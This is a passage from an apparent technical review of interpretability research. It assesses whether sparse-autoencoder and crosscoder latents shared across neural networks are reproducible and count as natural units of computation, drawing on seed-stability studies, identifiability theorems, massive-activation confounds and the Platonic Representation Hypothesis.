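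Removing a group of stable latents, which recurred at least 95 per cent of the time, damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which recurred at most 5 per cent of the time. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical constructions and broader meanings. This helps the case for universality, because the latents most worth comparing between networks are also the ones that dictionaries recover most reliably.

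Gerasimov and colleagues found some structure even in the unstable latents, which occupy much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, although their individual directions differ. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one dictionary did almost as well on another. Some overlap between dictionaries is unavoidable, because the region has an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space. The classifier's success is stronger evidence, and it suggests that different seeds often divide the same region along different axes.

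#### Larger dictionaries

The percentage of latents that recur can fall even if the number that recur does not. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings (single vectors that summarise whole texts) from two models. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries. That is roughly 2,900 latents, which would be only about 2 per cent of the largest dictionary.

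They explain this with a theorem. Suppose that activations really are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, numbered from the most frequent to the rarest, and that feature *i* is active with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. Under some further conditions, a well-trained dictionary of *m* latents recovers feature *i* whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where *C* is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of all the features outside the *m* most common. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so the guarantee extends to rarer and rarer features, while the common ones stay. The theorem assumes that linear features exist, so it can explain stable latents but can't prove that they are features.

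The same theory predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across different training sets. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, the median was 1 per cent. So the peculiarities of one collection of text can't account for all the latents, at least in these embedding models.

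In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) counted the latents that recurred between two seeds at each of five dictionary sizes. They used transcoders, dictionaries that predict a feedforward layer's output from its input, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents that recur | Share of the dictionary | Recurring latents that match a single neuron |
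|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

A dictionary about 32 times as large had only slightly more than twice as many recurring latents. At every size but the largest, most of the recurring latents were copies of individual neurons, with both the encoder and the decoder closely aligned to one neuron's weights. These latents are real, since neurons are parts of the network, but researchers could have found them directly in the network without training a dictionary.

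Many of the other latents stayed fairly close to their random starting points. In a TopK transcoder, the median cosine similarity between their final and initial encoder vectors was 0.48, compared with about zero for unrelated vectors. The random seed therefore partly determined what those latents were. This effect depends on the method, because most of the active latents moved a long way in a transcoder that used learned thresholds instead of TopK.

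Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding about neurons may not carry over to crosscoders, which usually work on the output of whole layers, where the contributions of many neurons are already summed. The finding about starting points carries over more easily. It is a particular concern in designs like Minder and colleagues', where each latent starts with the same weights for both models. Crosscoder studies could check for this by reporting how far each latent moved during training.

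### When another dictionary lacks a shared latent

A latent can be shared by two networks and still not reappear in a second dictionary trained on either one. Suppose two networks both represent the time of year as a position on a circle, each in a plane of its own activation space. One crosscoder covers the circle with three latents 120 degrees apart, for January, May and September, and can reconstruct any date from at most two of them. A crosscoder trained with another seed instead learns latents for March, July and November, which lie halfway between the first three.

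Both crosscoders rebuild both networks perfectly, and every latent in both has a relative decoder norm of 0.5. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other crosscoder, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual threshold of 0.7 none of them recurs. The networks share the circle, but its division into January, May and September comes from the dictionary seed. Paulo and Belrose mention that this could happen with concepts that don't fit a single direction.

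A latent can also go missing for less interesting reasons. The networks may have more features than a dictionary can hold, in which case each seed produces a dictionary with a different subset of them. The missing latent may then be a real feature of both networks, and training more dictionaries should eventually find it again. Or the latent may be little more than a remnant of its random initialization. Joint training can still give such a latent a sizeable direction in both networks, as in the earlier example of legal text.

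Both networks may therefore still carry the information that the missing latent tracks, but its absence undermines the claim that the latent is the unit in which they store it. This greatly affects any count of shared features. If a crosscoder labels 80 per cent of its latents as shared and 30 per cent of those recur with a new seed, only 24 per cent of the dictionary is both shared and reproducible.

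### Latents that split and merge

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE latents are not canonical units of analysis. In Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of the work, latents change with the size of the dictionary, and latents from different dictionaries can be merged. Leask and colleagues also trained a "meta-SAE" on the latents, which, according to Paulo and Belrose, broke them down into more specific ones.

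This complicates comparisons between networks. Two networks with identical features can look different if each has its own dictionary and the latents are matched one to one. One dictionary might have a single latent for animals, while the other has separate latents for dogs, cats and birds. A crosscoder would apply the same division to both networks, so they would look the same. Neither result shows which division the networks use, if they use one at all.

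Peng and colleagues dispute that latents only become more fine-grained as dictionaries grow. Their theory predicts that a broad latent that splits should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad concept and its parts. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on almost all the test words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, separate latents fired on prefixes such as "ab" and "ap", and the broad latent fired on only 24 per cent of the "ab" words. At larger sizes the broad latent recovered. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, so in this case the splitting probably came from too tight a limit on the number of active latents.

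That is a convincing explanation of this example. Across three concept hierarchies, the two largest sizes also gave the best average recovery at every level. But these results come from embeddings of whole texts, and the layers inside a language model may behave differently.

#### Same firing, different directions

Peng and colleagues' treatment of hierarchies also shows why comparing directions can exaggerate the disagreement between dictionaries. Suppose a network represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), and a text about a dog activates both at strength 1. Two dictionaries could describe the result as

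$$1\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = (1,1), \qquad 3\,(1,0) + 1\,(-2,1) = (1,1)$$

On texts about other animals, both dictionaries use only the "animal" latent. The two "dog" latents fire on exactly the same texts, but their directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.45, so they would count as different.

These descriptions are equally good under TopK, since each uses two latents. The sum-of-norms penalty is 2 for the first and 3 + √5, or about 5.2, for the second, so it strongly favors the first. This may be one reason dictionaries with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds. It also shows that agreement between seeds doesn't prove a latent is real, because a penalty can push every run towards the same description whether or not the network uses it.

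### Massive activations

In many transformers, a few dimensions take enormous values at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten language models and found that a single direction, the first principal component, held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. Any dictionary that rebuilds this one direction will have a high FVE, however badly it does on everything else. If the direction holds a share *w* of the variance, then

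$$1 - \mathrm{FVE} = w\,(1 - \mathrm{FVE}_{\text{dominant}}) + (1 - w)\,(1 - \mathrm{FVE}_{\text{rest}})$$

If the dominant direction accounts for 99 per cent of the variance (*w* = 0.99), a dictionary that reconstructs it perfectly but captures only half of the remaining variance still explains 99.5 per cent of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

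If two networks both have massive activations at the first token of a text, a crosscoder could explain most of the variance in both with a single latent for "first token", even if the networks had nothing else in common. The main comparisons of language models probably avoid the worst of this problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken left out activations with unusually large norms, and SharedSAE's FVE of about 0.8 would be surprisingly low if one easily reconstructed direction held nearly all the variance.

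Massive activations also make latents less reproducible. A dictionary can rebuild a large activation along (1, 0) with one latent in that direction, or with two latents whose sideways parts cancel, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) or (1, 2) and (1, −2). TopK does not favor one of these pairs over another, so different seeds produce different sets of latents. Removing one latent from a set upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so these latents rank among the most important in the dictionary.

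In five of the models, only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important latents recurred with another seed, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents matter more, and these results reverse that pattern only at the very top of the ranking. Over whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence.

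#### The crosscoder experiment

Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders of 8,192 latents on four pairs of activations, all from Pythia-1.4B. None of the pairs involves separately trained networks, so the experiment tests the crosscoder and provides no direct evidence about universality. The figures show how often latents recurred between dictionary seeds under TopK. For the last column, the researchers removed the dominant direction from both inputs before training.

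| Pair of inputs | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50, dominant direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of layer 12 | 67% | 3% | 91% |
| The same, with the dominant direction doubled in one copy | 60% | 4% | 83% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 73% | 3% | 93% |
| Layer 12 at step 71,000 and at the end of training | 70% | 3% | 93% |

Researchers who illustrate a crosscoder with its most important latents may therefore be showing the least reproducible ones. Thasarathan and colleagues took their main examples from the latents with the most energy, and one of their three vision models was DinoV2. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 96 per cent of the variance midway through a version of DinoV2. Thasarathan and colleagues used the final layer, where the problem may be smaller, as it had disappeared by the final layer in Pythia-1.4B.

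### Tests where there is nothing to find

The pair of identical copies is a null comparison for exclusive latents, because neither copy can have a feature that the other lacks. With a cut-off of 0.9 for the relative decoder norm, none of the sparsity rules produced any exclusive latents on this pair.

The results on the other pairs are less reassuring. On the same inputs from layers 12 and 16, 28 per cent of latents were exclusive with a weak sum-of-norms penalty and about 1 per cent with a strong one. With TopK, no latents were exclusive for any of the four pairs, which included identical inputs, layers four blocks apart and two stages of training. Finding only shared latents between two networks with this method is therefore little evidence that the networks learn the same features. The inputs in these four pairs are closely related, however, so the result could be correct for all of them.

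*ChronoLens* uses a more general kind of null. Its crosscoders compare languages or historical periods within one frozen model, so the inputs differ only in their text. For example, the real crosscoder receives one sentence from each language, always in the same order. The null crosscoder receives the same number of sentences, drawn at random from all the languages mixed together. Its positions don't correspond to languages, so any latent that appears specific to one position must come from chance or the training method. If the real crosscoder fails the twofold test described earlier, the researchers leave the question open rather than conclude that the languages are alike.

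Researchers can't mix the activations of separately trained networks in this way, because the networks have different coordinates. The nearest equivalent control is to pair a network with a copy of itself, which Jiralerspong and Bricken did not do.

#### Untrained networks

Both of these nulls guard against false differences. A test of universality must guard against false sharing, which requires comparing two networks that have learned nothing in common, and untrained networks are the obvious choice.

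In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, automatic interpretation still gave plausible descriptions of the latents. A plausible description therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything. This weakens the usual test for shared meaning, which relies on such descriptions.

An untrained network still gives every token its own random vector. Near the input, before the layers have mixed the tokens much, a large enough dictionary could learn one interpretable latent for "dog" and another for "Tuesday". A crosscoder trained on two such networks with different random weights could also use one latent per token, with the decoder direction for each network equal to that network's random vector for the token. The latents would all be shared, they would fire on the same text, and their descriptions would carry over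 from one network to the other, but all of this agreement would come from the text and the tokeniser.

A crosscoder between two untrained networks would therefore show how much sharing is possible without learning. If two trained networks shared 80 per cent of their latents and two untrained ones shared 75 per cent, we could infer little from the first figure about what networks learn. The kinds of latents would matter as much as the number. Latents for single tokens should readily appear in untrained networks too. A latent that responds to praise in many wordings would be much harder to obtain from random weights, and steering an untrained network with it should produce no recognisable effect.

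Training a crosscoder on a trained network and an untrained one would also be informative, because a latent with a sizeable direction in both would not be evidence of shared learning. Ge and colleagues came close to this comparison by including Pythia's untrained checkpoint in their crosscoder.

A comparison with a pair of untrained networks would not control for overlap in the trained networks' data. It is debatable, though, whether regularities that both networks learned from the same text count against universality or are what universality means.

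### Matching dictionaries after training

Post-hoc matching removes the most direct source of contamination, because each dictionary is trained on only one network. Lan and colleagues used it to compare language models, and Wang and colleagues applied the idea to a transformer and Mamba. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' work as identifying corresponding latents across architectures. These results predate most of the crosscoder comparisons and show that some correspondence appears without joint training.

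Dictionaries should count as separately trained only if they also started from different seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect this is why another group found good matches between the dictionaries of adjacent layers. Matching latents by their activations instead of their directions largely avoids the problem for unrelated networks, because the same starting direction represents something different in each network's coordinates.

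The choice of dictionary seed also limits how much agreement post-hoc matching can detect. If two dictionaries trained on the same network with different seeds share only 40 per cent of their latents, then even two networks with identical features would show a match of about 40 per cent. A 30 per cent match between different networks would then be three quarters of the expected maximum. Ognev and colleagues' two Qwen dictionaries provide such a maximum, but studies that report only the match between networks omit it.

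Training several dictionaries per network would raise the limit. If a feature has a 50 per cent chance of appearing in any one dictionary, the chance that at least one of five contains it is 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 97 per cent. For a feature with a 5 per cent chance, five dictionaries raise it to only 23 per cent. Pooling dictionaries would therefore help with latents that recur at intermediate rates, and Gerasimov and colleagues found relatively few of those.

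Post-hoc matching is most useful as a check on individual crosscoder latents. A latent deserves much more confidence if it also appears in several dictionaries trained on each network alone and those versions fire together on new text. Thasarathan and colleagues' most widely shared vision latents partly passed such a test. The check can't confirm a crosscoder's total count of shared latents, because a latent may fail only because the separate dictionaries divided the same region differently. It also doesn't remove the influence of the text, which is the same for both networks during matching. To account for that influence, researchers would have to repeat the matching on untrained networks and see how many pairs remain.

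## From shared latents to natural units of computation

The argument from shared latents to natural units of computation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Independently trained networks agree on many latents.
2. The training method did not create this agreement.
3. The best explanation of the agreement is that the networks represent the same variables as directions.
4. The networks compute with those variables.
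5. Linear features are therefore natural units of computation.

SharedSAE and the experiments that attach new models to a frozen dictionary support the first premise, at least for firing patterns. The second premise is less secure because the comparison between untrained networks is still missing. Even if both are true, the third and fourth need separate evidence.

### Every dictionary has a counterpart

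The most serious objection to the third premise starts from the finding that one network's activations are roughly a linear function of another's. Suppose the relation is exact, so that **a**<sup>B</sup> = *W***a**<sup>A</sup> on every input for some invertible matrix *W*. Then any dictionary that rebuilds A also gives a dictionary that rebuilds B:

$$\mathbf{a}^B = W\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i f_i\,(W\mathbf{d}_i)$$

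The activations *f* are the same in both networks, and the directions **d** can be anything. A dictionary of arbitrary directions therefore transfers just as well as one that matches the variables the network uses.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose network A represents French along (1, 0) and legal text along (0, 1), and *W* maps these to (0, 2) and (1, 1) in network B. The plain dictionary has one latent for French and one for legal text. An alternative dictionary has directions (1, −1) and (0, 1) in A, which become (−1, 1) and (1, 1) in B.

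| Text | Network A | Network B | Plain dictionary (French, legal) | Rival dictionary (latent 1, latent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| English contract | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| French contract | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both networks perfectly. The rival's second latent fires on any text that is French or legal, and twice as strongly on text that is both. This quantity has the same value in both networks, even if neither network ever uses it. The rival's first latent even looks more evenly shared by relative decoder norm (0.5) than the plain latent for French (0.33).

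Learning latents separately for each network wouldn't rule out the rival dictionary, because its latents fire on the same texts with the same strength in both networks. Steering might not rule it out either, since matching directions from any dictionary will have matching effects if both networks turn their activations into output in equivalent ways.

Real networks are only approximately linear functions of each other. SharedSAE's dictionary translated between models somewhat better than a plain linear map did, so this linear relationship may not account for all of the agreement. But it probably accounts for much of it, and there is a theoretical reason to expect networks to be related this way.

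### Why the same predictions can force a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a theorem about networks that choose among possible outputs, including language models. Such a model gives the next token *y* after a text *x* the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathbf{f}(x)\cdot\mathbf{g}(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\mathbf{f}(x)\cdot\mathbf{g}(y')\big)}$$

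Here **f**(*x*) is the activation vector at the last layer before the output, and **g**(*y*) is a vector that the model has learned for each token. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves a dot product:

$$\log\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} = \mathbf{f}(x)\cdot\big(\mathbf{g}(y_1)-\mathbf{g}(y_2)\big)$$

If networks A and B assign the same probabilities to every token after every text, the left side is the same for both, and so the dot products must be equal too. For activations with *M* dimensions, take *M* pairs of tokens and put the differences between their vectors into the columns of a matrix *L* for each network. Then

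$$L_A^\top\,\mathbf{f}^A(x) = L_B^\top\,\mathbf{f}^B(x), \qquad \mathbf{f}^B(x) = (L_B^\top)^{-1}L_A^\top\,\mathbf{f}^A(x)$$

The matrix in the last equation doesn't depend on the text, so B's final activations are a linear function of A's. The inverse exists only if the differences between token vectors point in enough independent directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. The condition requires at least *M* + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and its smallest version has 768 dimensions, so it easily meets this requirement.

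Two networks can be linearly related just because they make the same predictions, and the proof of this does not involve features. When two networks are related in this way, every dictionary of one has a counterpart in the other.

The theorem covers only the last layer, however, and most crosscoders for language models use middle layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that their last layers were much more closely related than three earlier ones. Those four models differ in width, which the original theorem doesn't allow. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction. In its version, the linear relation holds between the parts of the activations that affect the predictions. A wider network can have extra dimensions that the token vectors don't use, and these can contain anything.

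The requirement that the predictions be identical is harder to relax. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions can be made arbitrarily close while their final activations stay far from linearly related. In these models, each text's activation is closer in direction to the vector of the right output than to that of any other output. As the output vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the right output, and which outputs are neighbours hardly affects the predictions. For example, one model can put "cat" next to "dog" while the other puts it next to "truck".

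The same thing seems to happen in practice. Nielsen and colleagues found quite different representations in image classifiers that performed similarly well. In synthetic tests, wider networks had more similar representations. Language models may be more constrained than image classifiers, because the next word is often uncertain and the probabilities of the alternatives also restrict how the tokens can be arranged. Still, we can't assume that two real models are linearly related without measuring it.

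Marconato and colleagues' main result implies that finding the same linear property in several networks can be weaker evidence for universality than it appears. They show that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all the networks that make the same predictions or in none of them. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". If ten networks make identical predictions and researchers find this property in one of them, finding it in the other nine adds no evidence, because the theorem already guarantees it. Real networks don't make identical predictions, so finding it in a second network does add some evidence, but less than it would if the two networks were independent.

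### The reply from sparsity

For a collection of 100 French novels, 100 English contracts and 10 French contracts, the plain dictionary in the table uses 220 active latents and the rival uses 320. The linear map doesn't change the latents' activations, so the plain dictionary is sparser by the same amount in both networks. A method that minimizes the number of active latents would therefore choose it in each network separately.

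In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) studied when data have only one sparsest dictionary. They assumed that each data point combines at most *k* of *m* fixed directions. They showed that, under two conditions, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data equally sparsely must contain the original directions, though their order and scale may differ.

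One condition, the spark condition, is that no two different combinations of at most *k* directions produce the same activations. A dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) violates it for *k* = 2, because adding the first two directions produces the same activations as the third alone. The other condition is that the data contain enough different combinations.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment that resembles comparing two networks. In earlier work, they and their colleagues compressed small patches of photographs with a random matrix and then trained a sparse dictionary on the result. The dictionary's directions looked like noise, but its latents had the same activations as those of a dictionary trained on the original patches. The linear map had changed the directions but preserved the sparse description. Someone who believes in shared features would hope to find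 the same relationship between two networks.

#### Do real activations meet the conditions?

The spark condition, taken literally, is easy to meet. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary satisfies it if the space has at least 2*k* dimensions. SharedSAE uses *k* = 128 active latents, so 256 dimensions would be enough, and its models have more than a thousand.

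Noise makes the condition harder to meet. Garfinkle and Hillar proved that the recovered dictionary is close to the true one if the reconstruction error is small enough. But their guarantee for the activations weakens as sets of directions come closer to producing the same combinations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says heavy overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in language models. The dictionaries used to compare language models also typically leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained, so the errors aren't small.

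The demand for data is far beyond any real collection of text. One of Hillar and Sommer's guarantees needs *k* + 1 random examples of every possible set of *k* latents:

$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

For SharedSAE's 32,768 latents with 128 active, this is more than 10<sup>364</sup> examples, but the dictionary was trained on only 3.9 million positions. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires far fewer distinct combinations, but still an astronomical number of examples. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that fails them may still be unique, though the theorems don't prove that it is.

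How features occur together matters more in practice. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction can't reliably separate two features that always appear together without further assumptions. Sparsity can even favour the wrong answer. If every French text in a collection were a contract, a single active latent along (1, 1) would describe French contracts, whereas the plain dictionary needs two. The two networks would then share a latent for French contracts, although each represents French and legal text separately.

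Guarantees specific to SAEs also rely on assumptions that language doesn't obviously satisfy. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that features occur independently and equally often, but in real text, legal language and formal language often occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a modified training algorithm recovers the true features, but only for data from a particular statistical model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a result that requires extreme sparsity and features whose directions never point even partly the same way. Peng and colleagues extend their theorem to broad and narrow concepts that occur together, though it still assumes sparse sums of features.

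*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines identifiability in a way that researchers can test without knowing how the activations arose. An SAE is identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the latents. The large dictionaries in Paulo and Belrose's study fall well short of this, though the stable core that Gerasimov and colleagues found in smaller ones comes much closer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that retraining the language model together with its SAE, while pushing the decoder directions towards right angles to one another, makes the features easier to identify. But this changes the network, so it can't show that ordinary networks have such features.

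The reply from sparsity therefore works best for latents that recur when the dictionary is retrained with new seeds. Even for these, most of the support comes from sparsity within each network. If the linear map between A and B were exact, a dictionary trained on A alone would support the same conclusion. Because the map is inexact, B can still help rule out latents that depend on quirks of A.

### Shared text as a rival explanation

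A sparse dictionary could be unique, and the same in every network, because it describes the text. Most texts are about a few subjects and written in one language, so text itself has a sparse structure. Networks that respond to text in a sufficiently regular way could inherit that structure without learning to use it.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, provide a relevant baseline, although they used an overall similarity score instead of a dictionary. The score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If *X* and *Y* contain two networks' activations, with one row per input and the averages subtracted, then

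$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

The similarity score equals 1 when the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 when they are uncorrelated. Pairs of trained language models averaged 0.612, compared with 0.864 for pairs with random weights, so training made the networks less alike by this measure.

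This shows that shared inputs and similar architectures can produce a high similarity score without any learning. It doesn't show that untrained networks would share latents, since CKA depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. CKA also tends to be high when networks have more dimensions than there are inputs, and here there were 800 inputs and well over a thousand dimensions. Until someone trains a shared dictionary on untrained networks, shared inputs and similar architectures could still explain some of the shared latents.

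Networks trained on the same web pages may learn the same regularities because those regularities are in the pages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found that a rotation can match models trained on different languages, so networks can agree to some extent without identical training text. But people write about much the same things in every language, so similar statistics could still explain the agreement.

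#### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious explanation, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The main evidence is that as vision and language models grow, they become more alike in which data points they represent as close together. If the hypothesis is right, shared features reflect the world that produced the data, which would be a good reason to call them natural.

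Huh and colleagues' evidence uses 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. For each pair, they find the *k* nearest pictures in the vision model's space and the *k* nearest captions in the language model's space, then count how many pairs appear in both sets. If *k* is 10 and 3 pairs appear in both, the score is 0.3.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, showed that this depends heavily on the size of the collection. In a small collection, two models may both pick a vaguely related picture because nothing is closer. In a larger one, the vision model might find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car. With 10 neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 on the original collection to 0.008 on one of 15 million. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that the two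 kinds of model share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

Evidence also went against the claim that stronger language models match vision models better. The trend disappeared in a collection of a million pairs with 10 neighbours. Even in the original set-up, recent language models didn't continue the trend when their strength was measured on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Longer captions improved the match only until they reached somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap.

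*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* had already raised a different problem, that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappears once the scores are corrected for this, but the trend in shared neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues reply that the remaining agreement was also coarse, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand cover a broad category.

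For crosscoders, the comparison between models of the same kind is just as important. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Language models from different makers also ordered the images within a category almost identically when given their captions. Models can therefore agree on fine details, but this seems to depend on learning from the same kind of data. Koepke and colleagues describe the broad agreement between vision and language models as "expected from overlapping internet data". These results fit shared data as the explanation better than the idea that every network converges on the same picture of reality.

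Nearest neighbours can change even when features don't, so these results don't refute shared features. In the example of French and legal text, the English contract is closest to the French contract in network A, at a distance of 1. In network B, it is closest to the French novel, at a distance of about 1.4, while the French contract is 2 away. Both networks represent the same two variables, but with different emphasis.

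Shared data is also only a partial objection. If networks must track legal text to predict legal documents, a latent for legal text reflects both the data and what the networks have learned to do. The third premise still holds in a weaker form, that the networks represent some of the same regularities in their data. This leaves open whether they represent those regularities as directions and whether they use them.

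### A crosscoder can only return directions

If a network stored a concept in some form other than a direction, a crosscoder would still approximate it with directions, so a good reconstruction would not show that the network itself uses directions. To test this, researchers would have to train a dictionary with another kind of entry, such as planes, and compare it with the crosscoder at the same size and sparsity.

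In 2024, Engels and colleagues found concepts that a single direction can't represent. They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and discovered that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They call such a feature irreducible because it doesn't split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

If Monday is at angle 0, then day *t* has the coordinates

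$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/7),\ \sin(2\pi t/7)\big)$$

Tuesday is at about 51 degrees and Sunday at −51 degrees, so both have a first coordinate of 0.62. A network that used only that direction couldn't tell them apart. To move forward from a day at angle θ by an angle φ, it needs both coordinates:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "Which day comes two days after Monday?" In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, when they changed the position on the circle, the answers changed accordingly. In this task, the plane containing the circle is a better candidate for a unit of computation than any single direction within it.

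A crosscoder trained on two such models could learn seven latents, one for each day, and reconstruct both circles perfectly with one active latent at a time. All seven would be shared. The latents would fire in the same way if each day had its own unrelated direction, so their firing patterns and decoder norms would not show the circle. It would be visible in the angles between the decoder directions, because all seven directions would lie in one plane in each network. Few comparisons of networks examine those angles.

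The circle is a problem for the claim that natural units are single directions. It fits the weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis, which allows for small subspaces. Researchers who rely on shared latents would still need to work out which latents belong together, because the crosscoder doesn't group them.

### Do the networks compute with what they share?

A network can represent a variable without using it, so the fourth premise needs causal evidence. The best causal evidence from a shared dictionary comes from SharedSAE. Steering with shared latents worked for some topics and styles, but the effects of individual latents matched only loosely between models.

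Usama and Chang asked whether models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They then compared the models' activations at the last token of each problem using CKA, which can't show whether particular latents are shared.

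The main comparison covered 14 of the models. Their average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of them solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved, so they were slightly more alike on the problems most of them failed. Pairs of models that both answered wrongly were also more alike (0.959) than pairs that both answered correctly (0.897).

The difference varies a good deal by subject:

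| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Popular misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

These four figures average only about 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled. The mix of subjects probably differs between the hard and the easy problems, which could explain part of the pooled difference. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because few methods lead to the right answer, but they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. The finding that similar representations don't guarantee successful reasoning is better supported than the finding that models agree most where they fail.

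They also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways and then process it differently. If so, networks could share latents in their early and middle layers but use them differently later. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for the models' deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

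In a causal test, they trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, and applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed 1.5 per cent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 per cent on the larger set that at least ten had solved.

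Usama and Chang infer that the models share this information but hardly use it. However, the classifier may just detect how hard a problem looks, which a model doesn't need to represent in order to answer. The experiment is a good example of shared information that models hardly use, but it doesn't show that they use other shared features as little.

#### Compact proofs

In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test of mechanistic explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The aim is to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input always works, but it makes the proof very long. A network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

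An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, if the network finds the largest number by attending mostly to it, researchers can bound how much attention the smaller numbers receive and treat many inputs together. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof has to allow for larger errors, so the guaranteed accuracy drops. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the network's real accuracy.

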